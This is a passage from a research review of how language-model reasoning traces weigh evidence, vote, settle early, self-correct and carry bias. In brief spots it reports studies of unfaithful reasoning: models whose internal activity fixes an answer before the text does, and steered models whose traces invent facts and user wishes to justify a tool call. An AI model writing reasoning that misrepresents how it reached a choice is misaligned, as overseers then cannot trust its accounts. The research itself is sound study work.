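Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and events, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Showing the user's table twice moved the models' answers towards it by 30 percentage points on average, even though the second copy came from the same user. Two users with identical tables moved them by 34 points, but naming both users above a single table moved them by only 6. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than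 to the number of sources. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but in most cases did not fully restore their original preferences.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used false news reports about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, not a statistically significant change. When a note was added explaining that all the copies came from one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, but the note had little effect on the two smaller models.

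More copies did not always add weight, as acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4 with ten copies. Llama 3.2 also accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, which doesn't fit well with the same-source repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found. This matters for traces because all the repetition in a trace comes from one model and usually has no source labels. Rewording may not help a model discount the repetition. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naphade in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support.

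The models in Schuster's experiment had to answer without reasoning, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed a minimal amount. Longer reasoning might reduce the effect or increase it by producing more repetition. A researcher could test this by deleting repeated statements of the leading answer from a trace and checking whether a single objection then has more influence.

### Forcing a trace through contrasting roles

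Some considerations never enter a trace. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by five language models on 195 questions from a *New York Times* debate series. When asked for varied essays, the models together produced 98.1% of the main arguments that several human writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one had made. A model that seldom makes an unusual argument in an essay may also miss it when reasoning, though these results come from essays and not traces.

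One remedy is to train a model to reason from several points of view. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, developed a method called MultiRole-R1 for questions whose answers can depend on who is asked. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes roles that are likely to disagree about a question, such as people of different nationalities or followers of different moral philosophies.
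2. It reasons several times in each role, and the method keeps only the role's most common answer.
3. The method joins the reasoning of three roles, in random order, into one long trace.
4. The model trains on 2,700 such examples, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards both accuracy and varied wording.

Across four small reasoning models, training raised accuracy over ordinary prompting by an average of 14.1 percentage points on the three kinds of question used in training. The average gain on other kinds was 7.6 points, and the gain on AIME mathematics, one of those kinds, was 5.8 points. Prompting without training produced some of the improvement. On ethical questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3% with ordinary prompting, 78.3% when prompted to keep thinking from other roles' perspectives, and 82.0% after the full training.

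How much of the gain came from the roles is unclear. In one passage, Wang and colleagues credit the multi-role examples with 8.3 points of the overall improvement, and in another with 7.5. They did not train a model on single-role examples for comparison, so the extra training could account for some of that improvement.

Diversity increased less than the headline 18.3-point rise in the diversity score suggests. That score measures features of the wording, such as vocabulary and sentence length. The average number of different answers per trace is more relevant, and it rose from 1 to 2.07 on questions about global opinion, 1.41 on ethical questions and 1.44 on questions that test for social bias. An average of 1.41 means that at least 59% of the traces on ethical questions still contained only one opinion, despite having several roles.

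Whether a minority opinion survives depends mostly on how the researchers combine the roles' answers. For global opinion questions, the trace contains an answer for each role and the researchers score each one separately, so every opinion survives by design. For ethics, social bias and mathematics, the roles vote within the trace, so a lone dissenter among three roles loses. Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing the dissenter would change what the other roles conclude.

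The training examples may not encourage the roles to respond to each other much. The model reasoned in each role separately before the method joined the pieces, so later roles were not replying to earlier ones. The examples resemble a small vote written out in one document more than an argument among the roles.

### How a vote across traces works

If aᵢ is the final answer from sample i, self-consistency chooses the answer a with the largest count:

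count(a) = number of samples for which aᵢ = a.

Suppose ten traces answer the question about the night train. Four subtract the missing hour and get seven hours. Three leave out the clock change and get eight, two add the hour and get nine, and one miscounts and gets six. Seven hours wins with four votes and is correct, even though six of the ten traces are wrong.

Voting usually helps because there are many ways to make a mistake, so wrong answers tend to scatter, while correct reasoning leads to the same answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and no two of its wrong answers ever match, a vote over ten samples is right about 96% of the time. If all its wrong answers match, the vote is right only 27% of the time. (Both figures assume that the vote breaks ties at random.)

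Suppose six traces end with the answer eight hours and four end with seven. The vote returns eight, even if all four minority traces include the fact that the clocks go forward. This is a lost vote, whereas a lost argument doesn't affect even the conclusion of the trace that contains it.

A single trace has an advantage here because every reason stays in context while the model writes the rest. The HiddenBench agents, for example, did well when one prompt held all the facts. But a bad argument also stays in context and can cause errors in everything that follows, whereas an error in one independent sample cannot spread to the others.

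### When the most likely answer is wrong

With enough samples, a vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer, right or wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared voting with single samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be correct than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

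Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting can raise accuracy on one question by more than it can lower it on another. If the right answer is not the most likely one, the model gives it less than half the time, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most about 50 percentage points. If the right answer is the most likely of four, the model may give it only slightly more than a quarter of the time, and voting can then raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. The largest loss Bahuguna observed was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

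Strong agreement among samples was not a reliable sign that their most common answer was right. On the questions where the samples agreed most, that answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried voting only when a few initial samples disagreed, which saved computation but didn't improve accuracy.

Samples in the minority were confident too. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of the next best option. By the end of a trace, the model assigns nearly all the probability to whatever answer the trace reached. Among samples for the same question, this confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it could not show which minorities to trust.

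Both models are small and have no reasoning training. A stronger model's most likely answer would be wrong on fewer questions, but more votes would still not help on those questions.

A model that favours one wrong option in 70% of its samples will produce a wrong majority even if no sample influences another. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the agreement among wrong samples such preferences explain. They measured how often a model chose each wrong answer to a question in one set of runs, simulated independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the results with the agreement in a different run that had reached a wrong answer.

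For five open models, stable preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81–93% of it on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME problems. The rest of GPT-4.1's agreement could come from preferences that vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues caution that the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the difference between models may not be real. Either way, agreement among samples is mostly evidence that the model would give the same answer again. Koriat's theory makes a similar claim about people who consult their own considerations.

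### Correct minorities and the cost of rescuing them

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied how often the minority is right when agents disagree. Three agents, built on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions. The lone agent was right on 175 of those, or about one in four, so siding with it every time would have given the wrong answer on most of them.

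But the minority was right in only about one split in four, and He and colleagues calculate that always siding with it would rescue 175 answers and spoil 511, cutting overall accuracy by 19 percentage points. This assumes that the majority was right in the other 511 splits, although both sides can be wrong. By their accuracy figures, the vote was wrong on about 450 questions, including the 175 that the minority got right, so both sides were wrong in at most about 275 splits. The majority was therefore right in at least about 235, and always siding with the minority would still do more harm than good.

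A useful rule has to find the splits in which the minority is right. He and colleagues tried having GPT-4o read each debate and pick the winner, but it turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. They did better with a small statistical classifier that used 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept making new arguments. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy by 10 points, and the classifier raised it by 1.7. That gain may be overstated, because they tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions. With the best single threshold, the gain was 1.1 points.

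These were different models that had already talked to each other, so the results apply only by analogy to votes across one model's traces. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied such votes directly, using three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions. The vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one sample had the right answer in only 43% of cases, so most of the wrong votes did not discard a correct answer.

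Ma and Zhang then gathered eight new answers to each question and replaced the voted answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one. In some tests the new answers came from programs the model wrote to solve the problem, and in others from a second model. The table gives results from both studies per 100 questions. The studies used different questions and models, so only comparisons within a study are fair.

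| Study | When the vote is replaced | Answers rescued | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Always, in favour of the minority | 10.0 | up to 29.1 |
| He and colleagues | When GPT-4o prefers the minority | 4.0 | up to 5.4 |
| He and colleagues | When the classifier favours the minority | 2.2 | up to 0.5 |
| Ma and Zhang | When 5 of 8 programs agree on another answer | 2.8 | 0.7 |
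| Ma and Zhang | When 6 of 8 programs agree on another answer | 2.6 | 0 |
| Ma and Zhang | When 5 of 8 samples from a more accurate model agree on another answer | 9.0 | about 0.4 |

More reasoning by the same model helped little. The vote was replaced only if at least five of eight new traces agreed on a different answer, which happened in 1% of cases and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When the vote was wrong, the new traces usually failed to agree on any answer, and 31% of the time they confirmed the vote. Programs did better, perhaps because running a program does the calculation exactly, but Ma and Zhang did not isolate the cause.

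Adding Qwen3-30B's answers to the vote of a weaker 8-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 14 points, but the combined vote was still slightly less accurate than a vote among Qwen3-30B's answers alone.

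## Do traces settle on an answer too early, and can self-critique reopen it?

Traces often settle on an answer well before they end, and most of the later text confirms it. On mathematics problems this is usually harmless, because the early answer is usually right. Traces can also settle early on a wrong answer, as human groups do, but researchers have measured this much less, and mostly in small models. Asking a model to review its finished answer helps most when the model can check that answer against explicit conditions. On other tasks, the review also turns many right answers into wrong ones.

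### What follows the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy MATH-500 to the harder AIME. Another model read each trace and marked every line that gave a candidate answer, which didn't require solving the problem. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94%.

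The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a single reflection. They classed a reflection as confirmatory if it left the answer unchanged, and as corrective if it changed a wrong answer to a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

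These figures make the later text look less useful than it is. Later text can only confirm a correct first answer or replace it with a wrong one, so an accurate model will produce mostly confirmatory reflections however well it checks. The share of errors that the later text removes is a more informative measure. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average error rate was 19.1%, compared with 15.3% when it continued, so continuing removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, continuing removed more than half, cutting the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. The detector may sometimes have stopped a trace before a real candidate appeared, which would exaggerate the benefit of continuing.

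The models also reflected most on easy problems, where reflection was least needed. They reached a first candidate answer earlier on these problems than on AIME problems, and confirmed it more times afterward.

Confirmatory text was more useful for training. Kang and colleagues took traces that gave the right answer at least seven times and cut them at the first through sixth candidate answers. They then fine-tuned two small models on each version, using the same total number of training tokens. Training on traces with six candidates raised scores by 4.05 points compared with training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better reflection for only 0.3. Varying the share of training traces that contained a correction from none to all made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways of solving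 the same problem.

### Detecting a decision before the text states it

A model could settle on an answer before writing it down. Researchers can check for this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through the trace, or by cutting the trace short and forcing the model to answer at once. They can also shift the internal activity toward a different answer, which tests whether that activity affects the outcome or merely predicts it.

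Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) used probes and forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each trace up to a given point and report which answer, if any, the text had settled on. They call reasoning "performative" when the model's internal activity reveals the answer well before the text does.

The results depended on the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer accurately from the start, while Gemini, which read the text, could do so only later. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy changed over a trace, so a value near zero means that they improved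 together. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. On the hard questions, then, predictions from DeepSeek-R1's text improved at about the same rate as predictions from its internal activity, and GPT-OSS showed a weaker version of this pattern.

When an MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave one option over 90% throughout. On an MMLU question about Python 3, by contrast, the model at first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 it turned to the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

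Expressions of doubt were more common when the model was uncertain, but they also appeared when it was not. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The researchers found that neither the expressions of doubt nor the internal changes consistently came first.

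A successful probe shows that the model leans towards an answer, which, like a jury's first ballot, is weaker than a final decision.

### Where the answer becomes stable

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the commitment point by cutting traces after every sentence and forcing an answer each time. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, they place the boundary at the sentence with the largest rise,

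pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to emerge in one step. The boundary often came 13–23% of the way through Gemma's traces and 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. Its position depended more on the model than on the task.

Hedging and rechecking often continued after the boundary, with little effect on the answer. To test this, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they cut the trace at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it. When they changed half the numbers instead, 72% of answers stayed the same in the first case and 27% in the second.

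This comparison is not quite even, because cutting the trace also removed any chance to notice and repair the damage. The later text can still affect the result if it is misleading enough, since changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers.

There was good evidence of real uncertainty before the boundary. In many MATH-500 traces, gpt-oss-20b held one or more other answers, with an average confidence of 0.69, before reaching its final one. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). But separate traces of the same problem mostly passed through the same earlier answers, so a new trace added few alternatives.

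Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning helped. They left out questions the model could answer without reasoning, which are the most likely to show an immediate decision. They also required the full trace to raise the model's confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5, which excludes nearly every trace that settled on a wrong one. Their results therefore describe how early a right answer becomes stable.

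### Choices before the first word

Some choices are predictable before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a request and a list of software tools, and examined whether the models called a tool. Before the first reasoning token, a probe could separate the two choices with a score above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for both models on both benchmarks. The score dipped early in the trace and then recovered. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end over 80% of the time.

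The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11% to 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Pushing it in an unrelated direction reversed none of them.

The written reasoning often defended the altered choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but after the push it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which the push made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, the trace relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes.

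But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote its trace, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice was fully made before the trace began. The push also failed to change many choices. On one benchmark, GLM-Z1-9B still made 89 of 100 tool calls when pushed not to make them.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that these early signals are weaker on tasks that require reasoning. They tested five small models without reasoning training on yes-or-no questions. Before the models wrote anything, probes predicted their answers about anachronisms and social norms almost perfectly, with scores of 0.988 or higher. On logical deduction, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the steps also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, from 65% to 90%.

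### Early guesses that do not last

Forcing a model to answer partway through a trace can make the trace look more settled than it is. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) forced a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to answer after every 64 tokens of 1,500 traces on MATH-500. At the first point where three forced answers in a row agreed, with no sign of hedging, the answer was right only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the completed traces. In one trace, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct one, 46.

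Nearly half of the traces (736) settled on an answer and later abandoned it, and 84.2% of those ended with the right answer. A stricter rule, which stopped traces only after 12 matching answers, still stopped at 216 answers that the full traces later abandoned. Stopping would have prevented a correction in 155 of these cases and preserved a right answer in only 16.

Many early forced answers seem to be placeholders. Mo and colleagues asked two models for an answer at the same point in a trace, using two wordings, on three sets of problems. The replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Two annotators also examined a sample of 134 wrong answers on which the forced replies agreed, and judged that the model had settled on the wrong value in only a quarter of them.

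These results are compatible with Kang's finding that reflection seldom changes an answer. Kang and colleagues counted answers that the models wrote unprompted, whereas Mo and colleagues interrupted the models earlier and obtained guesses, many of which later changed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* partly avoids mistaking such guesses for settled answers by also tracking confidence.

According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the model first reaches its final answer. That count starts at the first trial answer that matches the final one, even if the model gives other answers in between, so it may overstate how much of the text is wasted.

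### Early and right, early and wrong

Settling early is efficient when the answer is right, and a failure when it is wrong but correctable. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that the value of stopping depends on a comparison at the same point in a trace:

gain from stopping = P(current answer is right) − P(final answer will be right).

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lower it by 25 points in the second. A probe that predicts only whether a trace will end correctly cannot distinguish these two cases.

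When a trace has settled early on the right answer, stopping it mainly saves computation. Zhou and colleagues took 379 traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 already had the right answer, and restarted each four times from that point. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but in 348 of the 379 cases all four continuations kept the right answer, and the losses came mostly from a few problems. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

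The lower accuracy of long traces doesn't show that continuing makes answers worse. Among the small model's traces that were still running, accuracy was 8.3 points lower at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048. But the traces that continued became 8.5 points more accurate over that stretch. The overall figure fell because traces on easier problems finished, mostly with right answers, and were no longer counted, which lowered it by 16.8 points.

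The same study comes close to testing how a misleading voice affects a trace. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a remark that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer instead. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the remark (94.4%). The model could rework these mathematics problems, so it might recover less well on questions where it has no way to check its answer.

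Evidence about traces settling early on a wrong answer is more limited. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option already ranked first by the midpoint of the trace and stayed there until the end. Right answers may settle just as early, so the figure doesn't show that early settling is a sign of error.

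Jo (2026) gives a clearer example in *Committed Before Reasoning*, which asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 attempts with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six. Letting it reason first helped only slightly. Nine of the ten correct answers came from attempts with reasoning, but under every set of instructions at least 85% of sampled attempts with reasoning were wrong.

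One trace compared walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash. It then recommended walking without establishing where the car was. Human groups also converge early in this way, discussing a problem fluently but leaving out the question that matters. Comparing walking and driving further would not have helped, because nothing in that comparison contradicts the advice to walk.

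Jo also used another model to interpret Qwen3-8B's internal activity just before its recommendation. In five of six traces that ended with "drive", the interpretation was still "walk". This suggests that walking was the default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it late, though six traces are very few. The study covers only one question and one small model, so it can't show how common such failures are.

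### Switching without finishing

A trace can also fail by dropping each idea too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found that early reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview switched approaches more often in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought. Hard problems may cause both switching and errors, so the correlation does not by itself show that switching causes errors. But when the researchers lowered the probability of words that introduce a new approach, accuracy rose without retraining, which suggests that some of the switching caused errors.

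Counting candidate answers misses this fault, because the model may abandon an approach before it produces an answer. Counting switches doesn't measure it well either, since most of the traces in which Mo and colleagues saw the model abandon an answer ended with the correct one. A better test would make the model continue an approach from the point where it dropped it, and measure how often it then reached the right answer.

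Prompting every trace to reconsider could help models that settle on an answer too early but harm those that keep switching between alternatives without finishing one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more selective method. The model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, looks for the one that contains an error, and resumes from the last correct thought. Models located and corrected their errors better this way than with an unstructured trace, and larger models located them more precisely.

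### The blind spot for one's own errors

In an early study of self-critique in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed it without outside information. Some apparent successes had depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail because they can't recognise an error or because they don't look for it. The benchmark puts the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. The blind spot is

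1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it 28.4% of the time after its own. The blind spot appeared even with trivial errors, such as a reply that begins by giving 1 + 1 as 3.

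Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% right to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. So the models could usually correct the error but did not do so without the prompt. Most of the usual training examples contain no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while traces from reasoning models contain many, which helps explain the failure. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 such traces cut its blind spot by 76%.

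Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. This is encouraging for multi-voice traces, because when one voice objects to another, the model is responding to its own text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) runs a similar test by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, inside the trace. It then checks separately whether the rest of the trace recovers and whether the final answer is correct.

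The 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in normal use, because Tsui planted most of the errors. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as a user's. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. The benchmark also gives "Wait" an advantage, since every item contains an error. A model that always changed its answer could do well on it, but would make correct answers wrong elsewhere.

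### Reviewing right and wrong answers

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested self-critique on right and wrong answers alike, using five newer models. The tasks included SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The others included BBEH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. These are some of the results, as shares of all questions:

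| Task | Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 75.6% and 93.6% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% and 100% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% and 34.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0% | 2.9% | 84.0% and 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% and 20.0% |
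| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 9.3% | 34.2% and 35.4% |

Self-critique worked best on SAT, where no model changed more than 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. Across BBEH tasks, the gain from self-critique was larger where judge models rated the answers as easier to verify (rank correlation of 0.65), which fits the pattern in human groups.

On the expert questions, the review often looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points overall, but it changed nearly two thirds of the answers it had got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a fifth of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, for a net gain of just over one point.

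A model can also revise its answer almost automatically. In Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to help another guess several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the game, so Stav and colleagues attribute the decline to that combination of model and task.

Their experiments compared self-critique only with the model's first answer. Self-critique uses more computation, and they did not test whether using that computation to sample several answers independently and take a vote would have produced the same gains.

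## Do several voices in one trace correct a shared bias or strengthen it?

Using several voices in one trace doesn't reliably correct or strengthen a shared bias. In most experiments, extra reasoning leaves a model's biases roughly unchanged. It nearly removed one bias in one model, on problems whose answers follow from rules in the prompt. Asking for several perspectives in a single response has sometimes slightly increased bias, but only in small models. None of these studies compares multi-voice traces with single-voice traces of the same length, which would be the most direct test.

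Extra voices amplify a bias only if they raise it above the single-voice average; if the bias stays the same, they have only failed to correct it. Most of the studies vary how long a model thinks, not how many voices it writes, so they can only approximate a comparison between one voice and several.

Several voices in one trace may do little to correct a shared bias. Many judgements that invite bias have no checkable answer, so reasoning training may give the voices little practice at correcting it.

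### Longer thinking and six decision biases

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer thinking weakens biases that psychologists have found in people. The test used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Every scenario had two versions, one of which contained a manipulation that should not affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number. Models answered by choosing an option on a scale of 7 or 11 points. The bias score is

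s = k × (average choice with the manipulation − average choice without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. Suppose that a model estimating customer renewals chooses option 5 of 11 on average, but option 7 after reading an irrelevant high number. Its score is 2/10, or +0.2. If it moved down to option 3 instead, its score would be −0.2. The size of the bias would be the same, but people would usually move the other way.

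Kraishan ran 12,350 calls on seven models from four families and compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart, which for GPT-5.1 was the same model with thinking switched off. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in every family, but the overall difference in the magnitude of bias was only 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Thinking for longer did not reliably reduce bias in any model, so reasoning failed to correct it. The closest result to amplification was a small increase in GPT-5.1 with thinking switched on, which appeared in one of two analyses.

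The models leaned in the same direction as humans only on anchoring, with an average score of 0.163. They reliably reversed the framing effect (−0.336). They also leaned in the opposite direction from humans on loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias, but five scenarios per bias were too few to establish those reversals. Availability had little effect.

The loss-aversion result may not be a bias. Kraishan assumes that both versions of a scenario contain the same relevant information, but also suggests that the models answered the loss-aversion scenarios as someone maximising the average payoff would. If such a person would answer the two versions differently, the versions must differ in something relevant. Loss aversion had the largest average score (−0.586) and accounts for roughly a third of the overall magnitude, so part of what the study counts as bias could be sound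 reasoning.

The models' reasoning traces were also short. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens, even when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged more, up to about 1,600, but their thinking could not be switched off. A trace of 117 tokens has room for little more than a proposal and an objection. Kraishan did not examine whether the traces contained several voices.

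An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios where it was tested. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### Turns in the trace and stereotyped answers

Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) examined reasoning traces in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, mainly using BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab with an app, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the question includes another sentence that makes the answer clear.

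For ambiguous questions, the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. If a model answers 100 such questions with 80 "unknown", 14 stereotyped and 6 opposite answers, its score is 8 points. For questions with evidence, the score is the difference in accuracy between cases where the evidence fits the stereotype and cases where it contradicts it.

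Luo and colleagues grouped the traces of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by how often they contained "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm". On ambiguous questions, accuracy and bias were fairly stable up to two such words and much worse with three or more. The pattern was weaker on other question sets. These words often introduce a new voice, so the result might suggest that more voices produce more bias.

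The turns could cause the errors, since each one gives the model another chance to bring in a stereotype. In one trace, the model first reached the correct answer, "unknown", then made assumptions about age and technology and gave a biased answer. But a hard question could also cause both the turns and the errors. If a stereotype already strongly biases the model towards a wrong answer, the model may waver more before giving that answer.

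The study can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing several traces of the same question would hold its difficulty constant, but a trace that had already gone wrong might still produce more turns. A better test would cut traces before the third turn, or make the turn words less likely, and check whether biased answers became rarer. Making such words less likely improved accuracy on mathematics in some early reasoning models, but that doesn't show how it would affect stereotypes.

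Three annotators examined 300 traces that ended in wrong answers. They found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a main reason for the answer and 74% brought in irrelevant or invented details. They did not examine traces that ended in right answers, so we don't know how common these faults are in those traces.

Switching reasoning off made bias worse. On ambiguous questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's bias score rose from 7.9 to 9.2 points, and a smaller distilled model's rose from 6.6 to 13.1. The traces therefore corrected some bias compared with immediate answers, but these models had learned to answer after reasoning and may be unusually poor at answering without it. All three reasoning models in the study were more biased on ambiguous questions than similar instruction-tuned models. This is not clear evidence that extra voices amplify bias, because the instruction-tuned models also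 wrote out their steps and the two groups' training differed in other ways.

A targeted review worked better than either. Luo and colleagues described the two faults to the model, showed it its own trace and asked for a new answer. This roughly halved the scores on ambiguous questions, to 4.0 and 3.3 points, but accuracy on questions with evidence fell by one to two points. Voting across samples also reduced bias on BBQ. On StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, voting raised bias by about one point in both models, which can happen when a vote reinforces a common error.

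### Holding on to a first answer

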